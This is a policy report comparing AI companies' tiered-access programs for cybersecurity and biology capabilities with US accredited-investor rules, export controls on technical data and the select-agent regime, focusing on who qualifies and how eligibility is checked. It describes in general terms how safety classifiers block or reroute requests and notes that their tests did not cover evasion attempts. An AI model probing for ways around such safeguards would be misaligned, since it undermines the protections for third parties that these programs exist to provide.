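# Tiered access to capable AI models: lessons from investor rules, export controls and select-agent research

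## Three access regimes and the restricted AI models that resemble them

Tiered access means giving users different capabilities of the same AI model depending on who they are and what they need it for. In 2026 two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, built programs of this kind around their strongest models, mainly for cybersecurity and biology, where useful and harmful work overlap heavily. A hospital's security staff and a criminal gang may search for the same flaw in the same software, and some of the methods behind a gene therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus. By checking who the user is, the programs try to help the hospital without helping the gang, which a company can't do if it blocks or answers all such requests.

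Governments faced versions of this problem long before AI companies did. US law has well-developed rules about who may have access to private investments, technical information about weapons and sensitive goods, and dangerous pathogens and toxins. Each of these three regimes has run for more than twenty years, so there is a record of what vetting achieves. The regimes have different purposes, which affects how much an AI company can borrow from each.

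### Private securities offerings

A security is a financial claim such as a share or a bond. The Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929, requires a company that offers securities to investors to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, unless an exemption applies. The company must publish a prospectus that contains audited accounts and describes the business and the risks. SEC staff may review the disclosure, but they do not judge whether the investment is good. The law aims to prevent people from losing their savings on investments whose risks the seller hid or the buyer could not assess.

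Registration is slow and expensive, and the Act exempts transactions that do not involve a public offering. The Supreme Court set the test for that exemption in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). Ralston Purina, an animal-feed company, had sold unregistered stock to its employees, including clerks and an electrician. The company argued that an offer to selected employees was not a public one. The Court held that the exemption depends on whether the people receiving the offer need the Act's protection, and that people who can "fend for themselves" do not need it. The employees did need it because they had no access to the information that registration would have given them.

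A company cannot easily judge which buyers are "able to fend for themselves." In 1982 the SEC adopted Regulation D, which replaced much of the guesswork with categories. The main one is the accredited investor, a person or organization that US securities rules allow to buy private offerings without the protections of registration. Banks and large funds qualify, as do individuals who pass a test of wealth, income or professional credentials. Rule 506 of Regulation D lets a company raise an unlimited sum from accredited investors. One version of the rule, 506(b), also allows up to 35 other purchasers who know enough to evaluate the investment, but bars the company from advertising. The other version, 506(c), allows advertising if every purchaser is accredited and the company takes reasonable steps to verify this.

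The company selling the securities, not the SEC, decides which buyers qualify. It files a short notice with the SEC after the first sale and remains liable for fraud. The SEC estimated that exempt offerings of all kinds, including these, raised about $2.7 trillion in 2019, compared with $1.2 trillion for registered offerings.

The United Kingdom and the European Union sort the clients of financial firms in a similar way. The EU's main investment-services directive, MiFID II, divides them into retail clients, professional clients and eligible counterparties, which are mostly banks and other large institutions. Britain kept the scheme after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority enforces it. A professional client receives less regulatory protection because it is presumed to have experience and financial resources. The firm classifies its clients, as the issuer classifies investors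 in the United States.

A British and European rule limiting leverage in contracts for difference comes close to tiered access to AI models. A contract for difference is a bet on the price of an asset the client does not own, and leverage lets the client bet a multiple of the money put down. UK rules cap a retail client's position at 30 times the deposit for major currencies and five times for individual shares. Both retail and professional clients buy the same product from the same firm, but professional clients may exceed those caps.

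### Technical data

Export controls cover information as well as goods. A country that bans the sale of a missile engine gains little if the manufacturer can email the drawings abroad. US rules therefore also restrict technical data, meaning information needed to design, make or use a controlled item. These controls are meant to prevent a hostile state, a weapons program or a terrorist group from gaining a military capability it could not easily have developed alone.

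The United States divides its export controls between two sets of regulations. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, which are listed on the US Munitions List. The State Department administers them under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use and commercial items, such as machine tools, advanced chips and certain chemicals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them, now under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The term for controlled information is "technical data" in ITAR and "technology" in the EAR.

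Under the EAR, an exporter first classifies the item, then looks at the destination, the recipient and the intended use, and applies for a license if that combination requires one. Most ordinary commercial goods need no license for most destinations. ITAR is stricter and requires State Department approval or a specific exemption for almost any transfer of technical data abroad, even to a recipient in an allied country.

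Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, an engineer in Ohio makes a deemed export by showing a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague who is a foreign citizen without permanent US residence. ITAR has an equivalent rule. Both sets of regulations exclude information that is already public and much basic research that scientists intend to publish.

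Export controls already affect AI companies directly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an export-control order in June 2026 interrupted access to two of the company's models, and Anthropic restored one of them, Mythos 5, to a set of US organizations only after the government approved.

### Select agents

The US government keeps a list of pathogens and toxins, called select agents, that only registered institutions and approved people may hold. The list has roughly sixty entries, including the pathogens that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola and the toxin that causes botulism. It also includes livestock and crop diseases that pose little or no danger to people but could ruin a harvest or close an export market.

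The select-agent regime grew out of two incidents. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial culture collection. Owning the bacteria was not itself a crime, and he was convicted of wire fraud for false statements in his order. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on the transfer of dangerous agents. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 extended the controls from transfer to possession and use.

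The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC oversees agents that threaten human health, and the USDA oversees those that threaten animals and plants. For agents that threaten both, an institution can deal with either agency. An institution registers with the government, names the agents it will hold and the work it will do, and accepts inspections. It also appoints a Responsible Official, who answers to the government for compliance. Each person must pass a security risk assessment, a background check by the FBI, before getting access. The government must also authorize each transfer between registered laboratories in advance.

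The select-agent regime is the narrowest of the three. It covers a short list of materials, a little over two hundred institutions in recent years, and thousands of people. A government agency has the name of every person approved for access, while the SEC has no such list of accredited investors.

### Whom the rules protect

Investor rules mainly protect the person seeking access. They restrict sales to buyers who are not accredited because those buyers might lose money, and they allow sales to accredited buyers on the assumption that they can judge the risk or survive the loss. Export controls and select-agent rules protect everyone else from the person who gets access. A foreign weapons laboratory could use the drawings it receives to harm others, and the FBI screens microbiologists because they could misuse the pathogens they handle. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an Army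 scientist whose job included working with anthrax.

The division is imperfect, since investor protection also supports general confidence in markets, and safety requirements for select-agent research also protect laboratory staff. But the main purpose of each regime is clear, and restricted AI models belong with export controls and select agents because wrongly giving a criminal a model that can break into computer networks harms the networks' owners.

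The investor analogy has limits. Investors can consent to a risk because the money at stake is their own, but a user of an AI model cannot consent on behalf of a bank whose systems the model might help someone attack. Wealth is also a poor guide to who should have access. It roughly measures whether a person can absorb a loss, but not their intent, so a wealth test for cyber capabilities would admit a well-funded ransomware gang and exclude the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software.

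An investor who overstates their income to enter a private offering gives up a protection and bears most of the consequences, but someone who lies to get an unrestricted AI model may be the person the check is meant to stop. An honor system that is tolerable for investors could therefore be reckless for AI, at least when the model's capabilities are dangerous enough.

The investor regime is still a useful comparison because it resembles AI access more in how it works than in its purpose. Private firms decide who qualifies, using categories fixed in advance, at a scale that a government licensing office would struggle to match. AI companies are in much the same position, except that they have largely written their own categories.

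### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic mostly restricts capabilities by putting different safeguards on the same model, which costs less than training a weaker model for the public. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models released on November 9, 2026 are the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards.

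The difference lies largely in safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block certain requests or outputs. According to Anthropic's description at the launch of the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, the classifiers screened for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). If a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious, so some of the flagged requests were harmless. In biology and chemistry it went further and sent most requests to the weaker model.

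Mythos 5 was the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned the reverse for biologists, lifting the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cybersecurity ones. The company can therefore adjust the safeguards for each field separately, so a vetted virologist does not have to be given hacking capabilities too.

Users of the public version lose little outside the restricted fields. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. In the restricted fields, users can lose the model's help entirely. In Anthropic's June tests of offensive cyber tasks, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers were set to block requests outright. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, so they measure what an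 ordinary user would lose but not what a determined attacker could recover.

For both 5.2 models, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A customer cannot get the less restricted version by paying a higher rate.

An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers can decide with each request how much of the model a user gets. None of the older regimes can divide what they control so finely. A laboratory that receives a vial of plague bacteria has the whole organism, and a foreign engineer who has read a drawing keeps what he or she learned from it.

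### Anthropic's programs

Anthropic began the first program, Project Glasswing, in April 2026 to give a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organizations that secure the world's most critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The project started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 more organizations in June, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

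A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, meanwhile gave vetted security teams reduced safeguards on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, 2026 the company merged the two into one program with three tiers, which it set out in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every tier includes the same models, Mythos among them. What changes from tier to tier is the work that the safeguards let through, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current terms:

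- **Defense Access** covers incident response, the analysis of malicious software, and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply as well as organizations.
- **Red Team Access** adds authorized attacks on an organization's systems to find their weaknesses, including the development of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organizations can apply, and each may have up to 75 approved users.
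- **Specialized Access** is for authorized attack testing of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. It is also limited to organizations, with up to 25 approved users each.

Some activities remain off limits at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic reviews each applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), so the group that was once the whole Mythos program is now its top level. Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure, and running such infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for Specialized Access.

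People outside the program can make limited use of Mythos through Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers that returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never instructs the model directly. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model toward harm, and that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a list of unpatched flaws is itself useful to an attacker. That is one reason it matters that the product scans code the customer owns.

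The company has kept adjusting these arrangements. On October 8 Anthropic (2026) introduced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. It also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects for flaws. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to the Cyber Verification Program after the model's release in November. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* stated that the company was not yet reviewing applications from firms that wanted to build the restricted capabilities into products for their own customers. The company now accepts these applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

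Researchers can apply for access to the advanced biological capabilities of Mythos 5.2 through a separate program, the Life Sciences Verification Program. It grew out of a plan Anthropic announced in June to admit a small number of researchers from a range of life-science organizations.

### OpenAI's programs, and Google

OpenAI's counterpart in cybersecurity is Daybreak, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber. It has two tiers that require approval, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, above a standard level for everyone else. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Red is for advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red.

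OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards across its tiers, while Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies the safeguards. Blue reduces refusals on older general models and on two of the GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Only Red loosens the safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model that other customers cannot use. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red, which in effect creates a further tier. Even after approval, an administrator must grant the user access, and the looser setting stays off until someone selects it for a request.

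In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI says it does not expect identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and describes them as one layer on top of its existing safeguards.

OpenAI offers two levels of access for biology. A Trusted Access program lets vetted organizations use its general models for legitimate life-science work. Organizations that need its most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

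Google's position is less clear. In 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organizations for research, and it opened its "AI co-scientist" to a group of trusted testers. The core of the Anthropic and OpenAI programs is giving vetted users looser safeguards on a general model. Google's two offers only gave early access to particular products, so they are at best partial equivalents. Google was also one of the first Glasswing participants, and customers can reach all three of Anthropic's cyber tiers through its cloud.

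The AI programs have the same protective purpose as export controls and select-agent rules, but a private party controls access, as in securities offerings. The programs rest mainly on contracts. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

| Regime | Thing controlled | Person protected | Gatekeeper | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private securities offerings | Investments sold without full registration or retail protections | Mainly the investor | The company selling the security or the financial firm, under rules of the SEC or of UK and EU regulators | Securities Act of 1933 and Regulation D; MiFID II and UK conduct rules |
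| Export controls on technical data | Information needed to design, make or use controlled items | The United States, its allies and others whom a hostile recipient could harm | State Department (ITAR); Commerce Department (EAR) | Arms Export Control Act of 1976; Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Select agents | Listed pathogens and toxins | The public, livestock and crops | CDC and USDA, with FBI background checks | Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 |
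| Tiered access to AI models | Cybersecurity and biology capabilities of the strongest models | Third parties whom a user could harm | The AI company, with US government review for Anthropic's highest cyber tier | Mainly contract and company policy; export controls where the government applies them |

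## Who qualifies: wealth, nationality, background and professional need

Each regime screens applicants by something it can check, such as wealth, nationality, criminal record or job, because it can't observe what matters most. A company selling shares cannot tell whether a buyer will understand the risks, and the FBI cannot tell whether a microbiologist will one day mail anthrax. Any substitute will wrongly admit some people and exclude others, but some substitutes are much worse than others.

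In the Ralston Purina case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an appeals judge who had written that an offer of shares to all redheaded men is still a public offering, because hair color bears "no sensible relation" to the purpose of the selection. Wealth, nationality and professional need all bear some relation to the purposes they serve, so they can be compared by how close that relation is.

### Investors: wealth as a stand-in for knowledge

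Ralston Purina said it had offered stock only to "key employees." At trial, it defined the term to include anyone eligible for promotion, anyone other employees looked to, and people who were ambitious and sympathetic to management. In 1949 alone, 414 employees bought shares. The Court considered the company's reasons for choosing them irrelevant and required it to prove the buyers had the information they needed. Senior executives might pass that test because of their position, but a stock clerk would not.

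Regulation D replaced this inquiry with financial thresholds. Under Rule 501(a), a person qualifies as an accredited investor with a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse, not counting their main home. A person can also qualify with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years, or $300,000 jointly with a spouse or partner, and a reasonable expectation of the same this year. Meeting either threshold doesn't show that the investor has the information the Court cared about. Defenders of the rule usually argue that wealthy people can judge an investment, pay someone to judge it for them, or afford the loss.

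Economists at the SEC have tested part of that defense. *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative survey of 6,392 people. Accredited investors correctly answered an average of 5.9 of 11 questions about mutual funds, and investors who did not qualify answered 3.7. On three questions about probability, the averages were 1.6 and 1.4, a gap of less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Wealthier people therefore tend to know more, but the association is so weak that many people who qualify must know less than many who do not.

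The survey better supports the idea that wealthy people can pay for advice. About 45% of accredited investors used a financial professional to help with investment decisions, against 19% of other investors. But 16.6% of accredited investors reported that someone had once convinced them to invest by promising a high or guaranteed return, against 10.1% of the others. The question was meant to detect fraud without naming it, but some respondents may have been thinking of an ordinary bank deposit. Accredited investors are also older and have more money to attract swindlers. Still, the result gives no reason to think that wealth protects people from bad investment pitches.

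The SEC set the thresholds of $1 million in net worth and $200,000 in income in 1982 and has never adjusted them for inflation. SEC staff estimate that the share of US households that qualify rose from 1.8% (about 1.5 million) in 1983 to 18.5% (24.3 million) in 2022. According to InvestmentNews' *Private securities investor threshold needs a rethink, warns advisor*, the SEC calculated that indexed thresholds would have reached about $3 million in net worth and $607,000 in income by 2022. It expected about 30% of households to qualify under the current thresholds by 2032. Financial Planning's *Once-exclusive 'accredited investor' tag* reports that SEC staff project that nearly half of all households will qualify within 20 years.

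The share of individuals who qualify is lower than the share of households. Carman and colleagues put it at 12.6%, and most of these people qualify through net worth. Leaving out retirement accounts would cut the figure to 9.4%. The SEC tightened the rule once, in 2011, when it excluded the main home from net worth. The share of households with access to private offerings still grew tenfold, without any regulator deciding that it should, because prices, incomes and wealth outside the main home rose while the thresholds did not change.

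UK rules let companies promote unlisted shares to "high-net-worth" individuals, a category separate from professional clients. On January 31, 2024, the Treasury raised the income threshold from £100,000 to £170,000 and the net-asset threshold from £250,000 to £430,000 to correct for inflation. Start-ups and investor groups objected that this would shrink the supply of early-stage funding and disproportionately exclude women and people outside London. The Treasury restored the old figures on March 27. As a threshold goes longer without adjustment, more people come to depend on it and the eventual correction has to be larger.

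### Replacing wealth with a knowledge test

In 2020 the SEC added a way to qualify that does not depend on wealth, acknowledging that the wealth tests had shut people out "regardless of their financial sophistication" (SEC, 2020). People who hold a Series 7, 65 or 82 securities license now qualify, as do knowledgeable employees of private funds when they invest in those funds.

The licenses are more closely related to investment knowledge than wealth is, but few people hold one. In the SEC survey, 1.7% of respondents said they did, and 61% of that group qualified in no other way. The true share is probably lower than 1.7%. Carman and colleagues cite industry figures for the end of 2023 that show about 628,000 registered brokerage representatives and 401,000 investment adviser representatives, together well under 1% of American adults.

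Congress and the SEC are considering broader criteria for accredited investors. On December 11, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the INVEST Act by 302 votes to 123. The bill would count education, professional credentials and experience alongside wealth, according to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of "Accredited Investor"*. It would also create an investment exam and, according to AltsWire's *House Passes INVEST Act to Modernize Capital Markets*, adjust the financial thresholds for inflation every five years. Indexing from today's levels would slow the growth in eligible households without reversing it. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that the bill was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee behind other priorities, including a bill on digital assets.

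Another House bill would let a person qualify by taking professional advice, Almazora (2026) reported in July in *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients*. The investor would need neither wealth nor knowledge if a broker or registered adviser supplied the judgment.

The SEC began its own process on September 30, 2026, by asking for public comment on an exam that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, would develop (SEC, 2026). It also asked whether to accept accountants, chartered financial analysts, certified financial planners and holders of some further FINRA licenses. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Takes Two-Track Approach to Private Assets*, reports that the exam would cost about $100, take two hours and have roughly 75 multiple-choice questions. Anyone aged 18 or over could take it, and a pass would last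 ten years. On November 30, Alois (2026), in *Robinhood CEO Advocates On Behalf Of Accredited Investor Expansion, Exam*, still described the rule change as forthcoming.

An exam measures whether someone understands a risk, but not whether they can afford it. According to AltsWire's *SEC Committee Says Accredited Investor Test Is Outdated*, an SEC advisory committee preferred credentials or an exam to wealth if policymakers widened access, but suggested that investors who qualified without wealth could face a limit on how much they invest, such as 10% of their income or net worth. Financial Planning's *SEC advisory panel resists push to update investor criteria* reports that one member, the Ohio securities commissioner Andrea Seidt, called the present all-or-nothing approach flawed. She still opposed moving unsophisticated investors from no access to full access. A cap limits how much a wrongly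 qualified investor can lose, so the qualifying test does not have to be as accurate.

The European rules already combine wealth with experience. Banks, large companies and similar bodies count as professional clients automatically. An individual can ask for the same status, and under MiFID II must meet two of three conditions:

- an average of ten sizeable trades per quarter in the relevant market over the past year
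- a portfolio, including cash, worth more than €500,000
- at least a year in a financial-sector job that requires knowledge of the transactions involved

The firm must also assess the client's expertise, experience and knowledge. The two-of-three rule prevents anyone from qualifying on wealth alone, but a wealthy client who trades often can still qualify without trading well. In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority reported that between 74% and 89% of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference, a product whose users tend to trade frequently.

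Firms also have a reason to approve their own clients as professionals, because professional clients can take larger positions and cost less to serve. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants to stop firms from offering clients incentives to "opt up" or presenting professional status as prestigious. Burness Paull's *Client categorisation* describes a firm that wrongly classed a client as professional even though the client's written account of past investing mentioned only "blue chip stocks."

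The FCA has proposed abolishing the two-of-three test for individuals and relying instead on a fuller assessment of the client's knowledge and capacity to bear losses. It would also create a route based on wealth alone for people with at least £10 million in investable assets. Macfarlanes' *Client categorisation reform* points out that some of these people will not understand what they are buying, and that the FCA would rely on informed consent and firms' general duties to clients to protect them. The consultation closed on February 2, 2026, and Skadden's *FCA Consults on Reforms to Client Categorisation and Conflicts of Interest* (2026) expected final rules later that year. The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 143* (2026) lists the rules its board made in June and July, and none of them came from this consultation.

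### Technical data: nationality

Export controls use nationality to estimate whether information will reach a foreign government. The two sets of US rules apply it differently to people with ties to more than one country. Under the EAR, a deemed export goes to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under ITAR, it goes to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence.

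| Person receiving the information in the United States | Destination under the EAR | Destination under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian citizen by birth who later became a Canadian citizen | Canada | Iran and Canada |
| Indian citizen who later gained permanent residence in Germany | Germany | India and Germany |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None (not a foreign person) | None (not a foreign person) |
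| Naturalized US citizen who kept a second passport | None (not a foreign person) | None (not a foreign person) |

An American company could share much dual-use technology with the Iranian-born Canadian as freely as with any other Canadian. To share military data with the same person, it would need the State Department to approve an export to Iran, and the department's policy is to refuse such requests.

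The EAR approach is simpler for employers, but a person can change how the rule treats them by acquiring a new citizenship. In 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general objected to this and recommended considering country of birth as well. The department sought comment on the idea in 2005 and dropped it in 2006 after universities and companies objected. Country of birth is harder to manipulate because it never changes, but it is a worse guide to present loyalties, especially for someone who left as a child or fled its government.

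Nationality is relevant to the danger when the adversary is a foreign government. A government can pressure citizens who plan to return home or have family there. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires Chinese citizens and organizations to assist with state intelligence work. But nationality is much weaker evidence about any particular person. Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who helped design the propulsion system of the B-2 stealth bomber, was a US citizen, so ITAR required no license to share technical data with him in the United States. In 2010 a jury convicted him of helping China design a stealthy exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile.

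The State Department has moved partly away from using nationality as a test. Since 2011 an ITAR exemption has allowed approved foreign companies to share technical data with employees who hold other nationalities. One way to meet its conditions is to screen employees for substantive contacts with restricted countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or continuing allegiance. Nationality alone does not bar an employee under the exemption, but such contacts create a presumption of risk. Contacts are harder to check than a passport, but they are better evidence of how information might leak.

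Employers sometimes apply nationality rules more broadly than the law requires. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that its export-compliance process discriminated against non-citizens. The department alleged, among other things, that the company required permanent residents to produce a foreign passport, although the law treats them the same as citizens. Companies have an incentive to be overcautious because the penalties for wrongly turning someone away are usually much lighter than the heavy penalties for releasing data to an unauthorized person.

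### Select agents: a clean record and a reason to be there

An applicant for access to select agents must clear two hurdles, one concerning the person and one concerning the work. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 175b, bars any "restricted person" from possessing them. The term covers:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and any fugitive from justice
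- unlawful users of controlled substances
- people whom an authority has found mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- foreigners who are in the country unlawfully
- nationals of countries that the United States designates as state sponsors of terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents, and anyone acting for such a government
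- members and agents of terrorist organizations

The government can also refuse people it reasonably suspects of certain terrorism offenses or of working for a foreign power, so it can sometimes act on intelligence as well as convictions.

Much of the list resembles the categories of people whom federal law bars from owning guns. Officials can check most of it against records and apply it to everyone in the same way. But it mostly captures past trouble of a general kind. A decades-old conviction for tax fraud disqualifies a researcher who poses no danger, while a person who plans an attack carefully may have no record. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, had a history of psychological problems and outpatient treatment. But he had no criminal conviction or commitment to a mental institution at the time, so these categories probably would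 not have excluded him.

The requirement of professional need probably does more than the background check to limit the number of people with access. The 2002 Act requires an institution to have a lawful purpose for holding the agents and to give access only to people it determines have a legitimate need to handle them. The government decides who is too risky, and the institution decides who has a reason to be in the laboratory. A person needs both approvals, so a researcher with a clean record still cannot keep plague bacteria at home, and a laboratory director cannot admit a colleague with a felony conviction.

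Requiring a professional need for the material works as a filter partly because the need is hard to fake. Most people who want a dangerous pathogen for a bad reason do not work in a suitable laboratory, and getting there takes years of training and an employer's cooperation. But the requirement doesn't directly test intent, and Ivins met it.

### AI programs: organization, role and declared use

Anthropic and OpenAI select users mainly by their organization, professional role and declared use. This most resembles the select-agent requirement of a lawful purpose and a legitimate need. OpenAI says an organization applying to its biology program must have a verifiable identity and a research purpose consistent with its institutional mission. An approved organization may use the program only for the activities in its application, much as a laboratory registers particular agents for particular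 work.

Anthropic sorts applicants for Red Team Access into in-house testing teams, security firms, smaller firms and government teams, each with its own requirements. An organization needs another approval to do work for customers rather than on its own systems. An applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test critical systems. It must also identify the work it cannot do in the tier below, which is a stricter test of need than a good reputation in the field.

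These programs have to rely more on the applicant's declared use than the select-agent regime does. An inspector can visit a pathogen laboratory's containment rooms, which are expensive to build and are therefore evidence that the institution does what it claims. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model needs only an account and a plausible story, so the company has to look for other evidence that is hard to fabricate.

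Anthropic's professional certifications for security testers resemble the SEC's licenses and proposed exam, but skill affects risk differently in the two cases. An investor who understands the product is less likely to be harmed, while a malicious hacker with more skill can do more damage with a powerful model, at least on tasks where the model still needs expert direction. A certificate in attacking computer systems shows that an applicant belongs to a profession with legitimate uses for the model, but it gives the company little information about the applicant's intent.

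The programs rely less on background. Anthropic requires organizations in its two higher tiers to attest that they run background checks, but it publishes no equivalent of the restricted-person list, so in practice each employer can decide which findings matter.

Wealth is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, but it can still affect whether applicants can prove their need. An in-house testing team can support a Red Team application by showing that its organization has a recognized security certificate or has run a paid bug-bounty program for at least a year. Both cost money and don't show that the people using the model are trustworthy, but they do suggest that the organization takes security seriously and would have something to lose if it abused its access.

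Nationality already affects who can use the models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than 50% owned by entities from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. This kind of rule makes sense against the risk that a government will compel a company to hand over its access. It is much less useful against criminals. Suppose one applicant in 100,000 intends serious harm, and the rate is ten times higher among nationals of some country. Excluding them would turn away 9,999 harmless applicants for every malicious one, and malicious applicants from everywhere else could still apply. A hostile intelligence service could also work through a company in a country the rule does not cover.

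Professional need is a better guide than wealth or nationality because it connects the person to the particular capability. A hospital's security team has a reason to analyze malicious software but not to design a virus, whereas a wealthy citizen of an allied country may have no reason to do either. The company can also compare a user's stated need with what they later do. If the user works for an institution, colleagues and managers may notice if something is wrong.

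The strictness of the test of need should depend on what the company is restricting. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biological questions into three groups by risk. Models would answer questions about ordinary biology for everyone, and questions about subjects such as general virus-engineering methods only for verified researchers. The narrowest group includes protocols for obtaining live high-risk pathogens. Models would refuse these questions even from verified researchers, except for biosecurity specialists who passed further vetting in order to test the safeguards. If a company mistakenly verified someone as a legitimate researcher, that person would gain access to the middle group but not to the most dangerous material. Marshall and colleagues also observe that there is little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers, so companies have had to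 work out the criteria largely for themselves.

The main drawback of relying on institutional need is that it favors established firms. An established security firm can support its Red Team application with a single item in its own name, such as a recognized testing accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and provide evidence of recent client work. A new firm may therefore be unable to win the clients it needs to qualify, because it lacks the best tools. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are.

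## How eligibility is checked

A rule about who qualifies has little effect unless somebody checks that applicants meet it. Checks range in strength from a statement that a British investor signs and nobody examines to an FBI comparison of a microbiologist's fingerprints with criminal records. Stronger checks take longer and deter more legitimate applicants. Checks also differ in what a dishonest applicant has to fake.

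### Self-certification in the United Kingdom

British investors can make themselves eligible for promotions of some high-risk investments by signing a statement about their own wealth or experience. The high-net-worth statement uses the income and net-asset thresholds that the Treasury restored in 2024, and does not count the investor's home or pension. The sophisticated-investor statement covers anyone who meets one of four conditions:

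- at least six months' membership of a network of business angels, who are private investors in young companies
- more than one investment in an unlisted company in the past two years
- work in private equity or small-business finance in the past two years
- a directorship, in the past two years, of a company with annual turnover of at least £1 million

From 2001 the UK government required an accountant or employer to certify a person's wealth, and an authorized financial firm to certify that a person was sophisticated. Few investors obtained certificates, according to HM Treasury's *Financial promotion exemptions for high net worth individuals and sophisticated investors* (2021). Firms feared being liable if someone they had certified invested badly, and they charged for the checks they wanted to do first. Self-employed business angels often had no employer to ask. In 2005 the government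 let investors certify their own wealth and added a self-certified category of sophisticated investor alongside the old one.

A firm that receives an investor's signed statement has almost nothing to examine. The law requires the firm to believe on reasonable grounds that the investor qualifies, but the government interpreted this as requiring only a signed statement. An investor who complains later has to show that the firm misled them into signing, which is difficult if they spoke by phone.

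Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *To certify or not to certify*, measured how often people certify themselves when they are ineligible. In an online experiment for the FCA, participants received a small sum of money and saw a mock website for a property bond, in which they could invest only after certifying themselves. About 53% signed the standard form, which required them to type "I agree" and the date. A separate group, chosen at random from the same pool, answered questions about their income, assets and experience with nothing at stake, and only 16% gave answers that would have qualified them. Even if every eligible participant signed the standard form, about seven in ten signers were ineligible.

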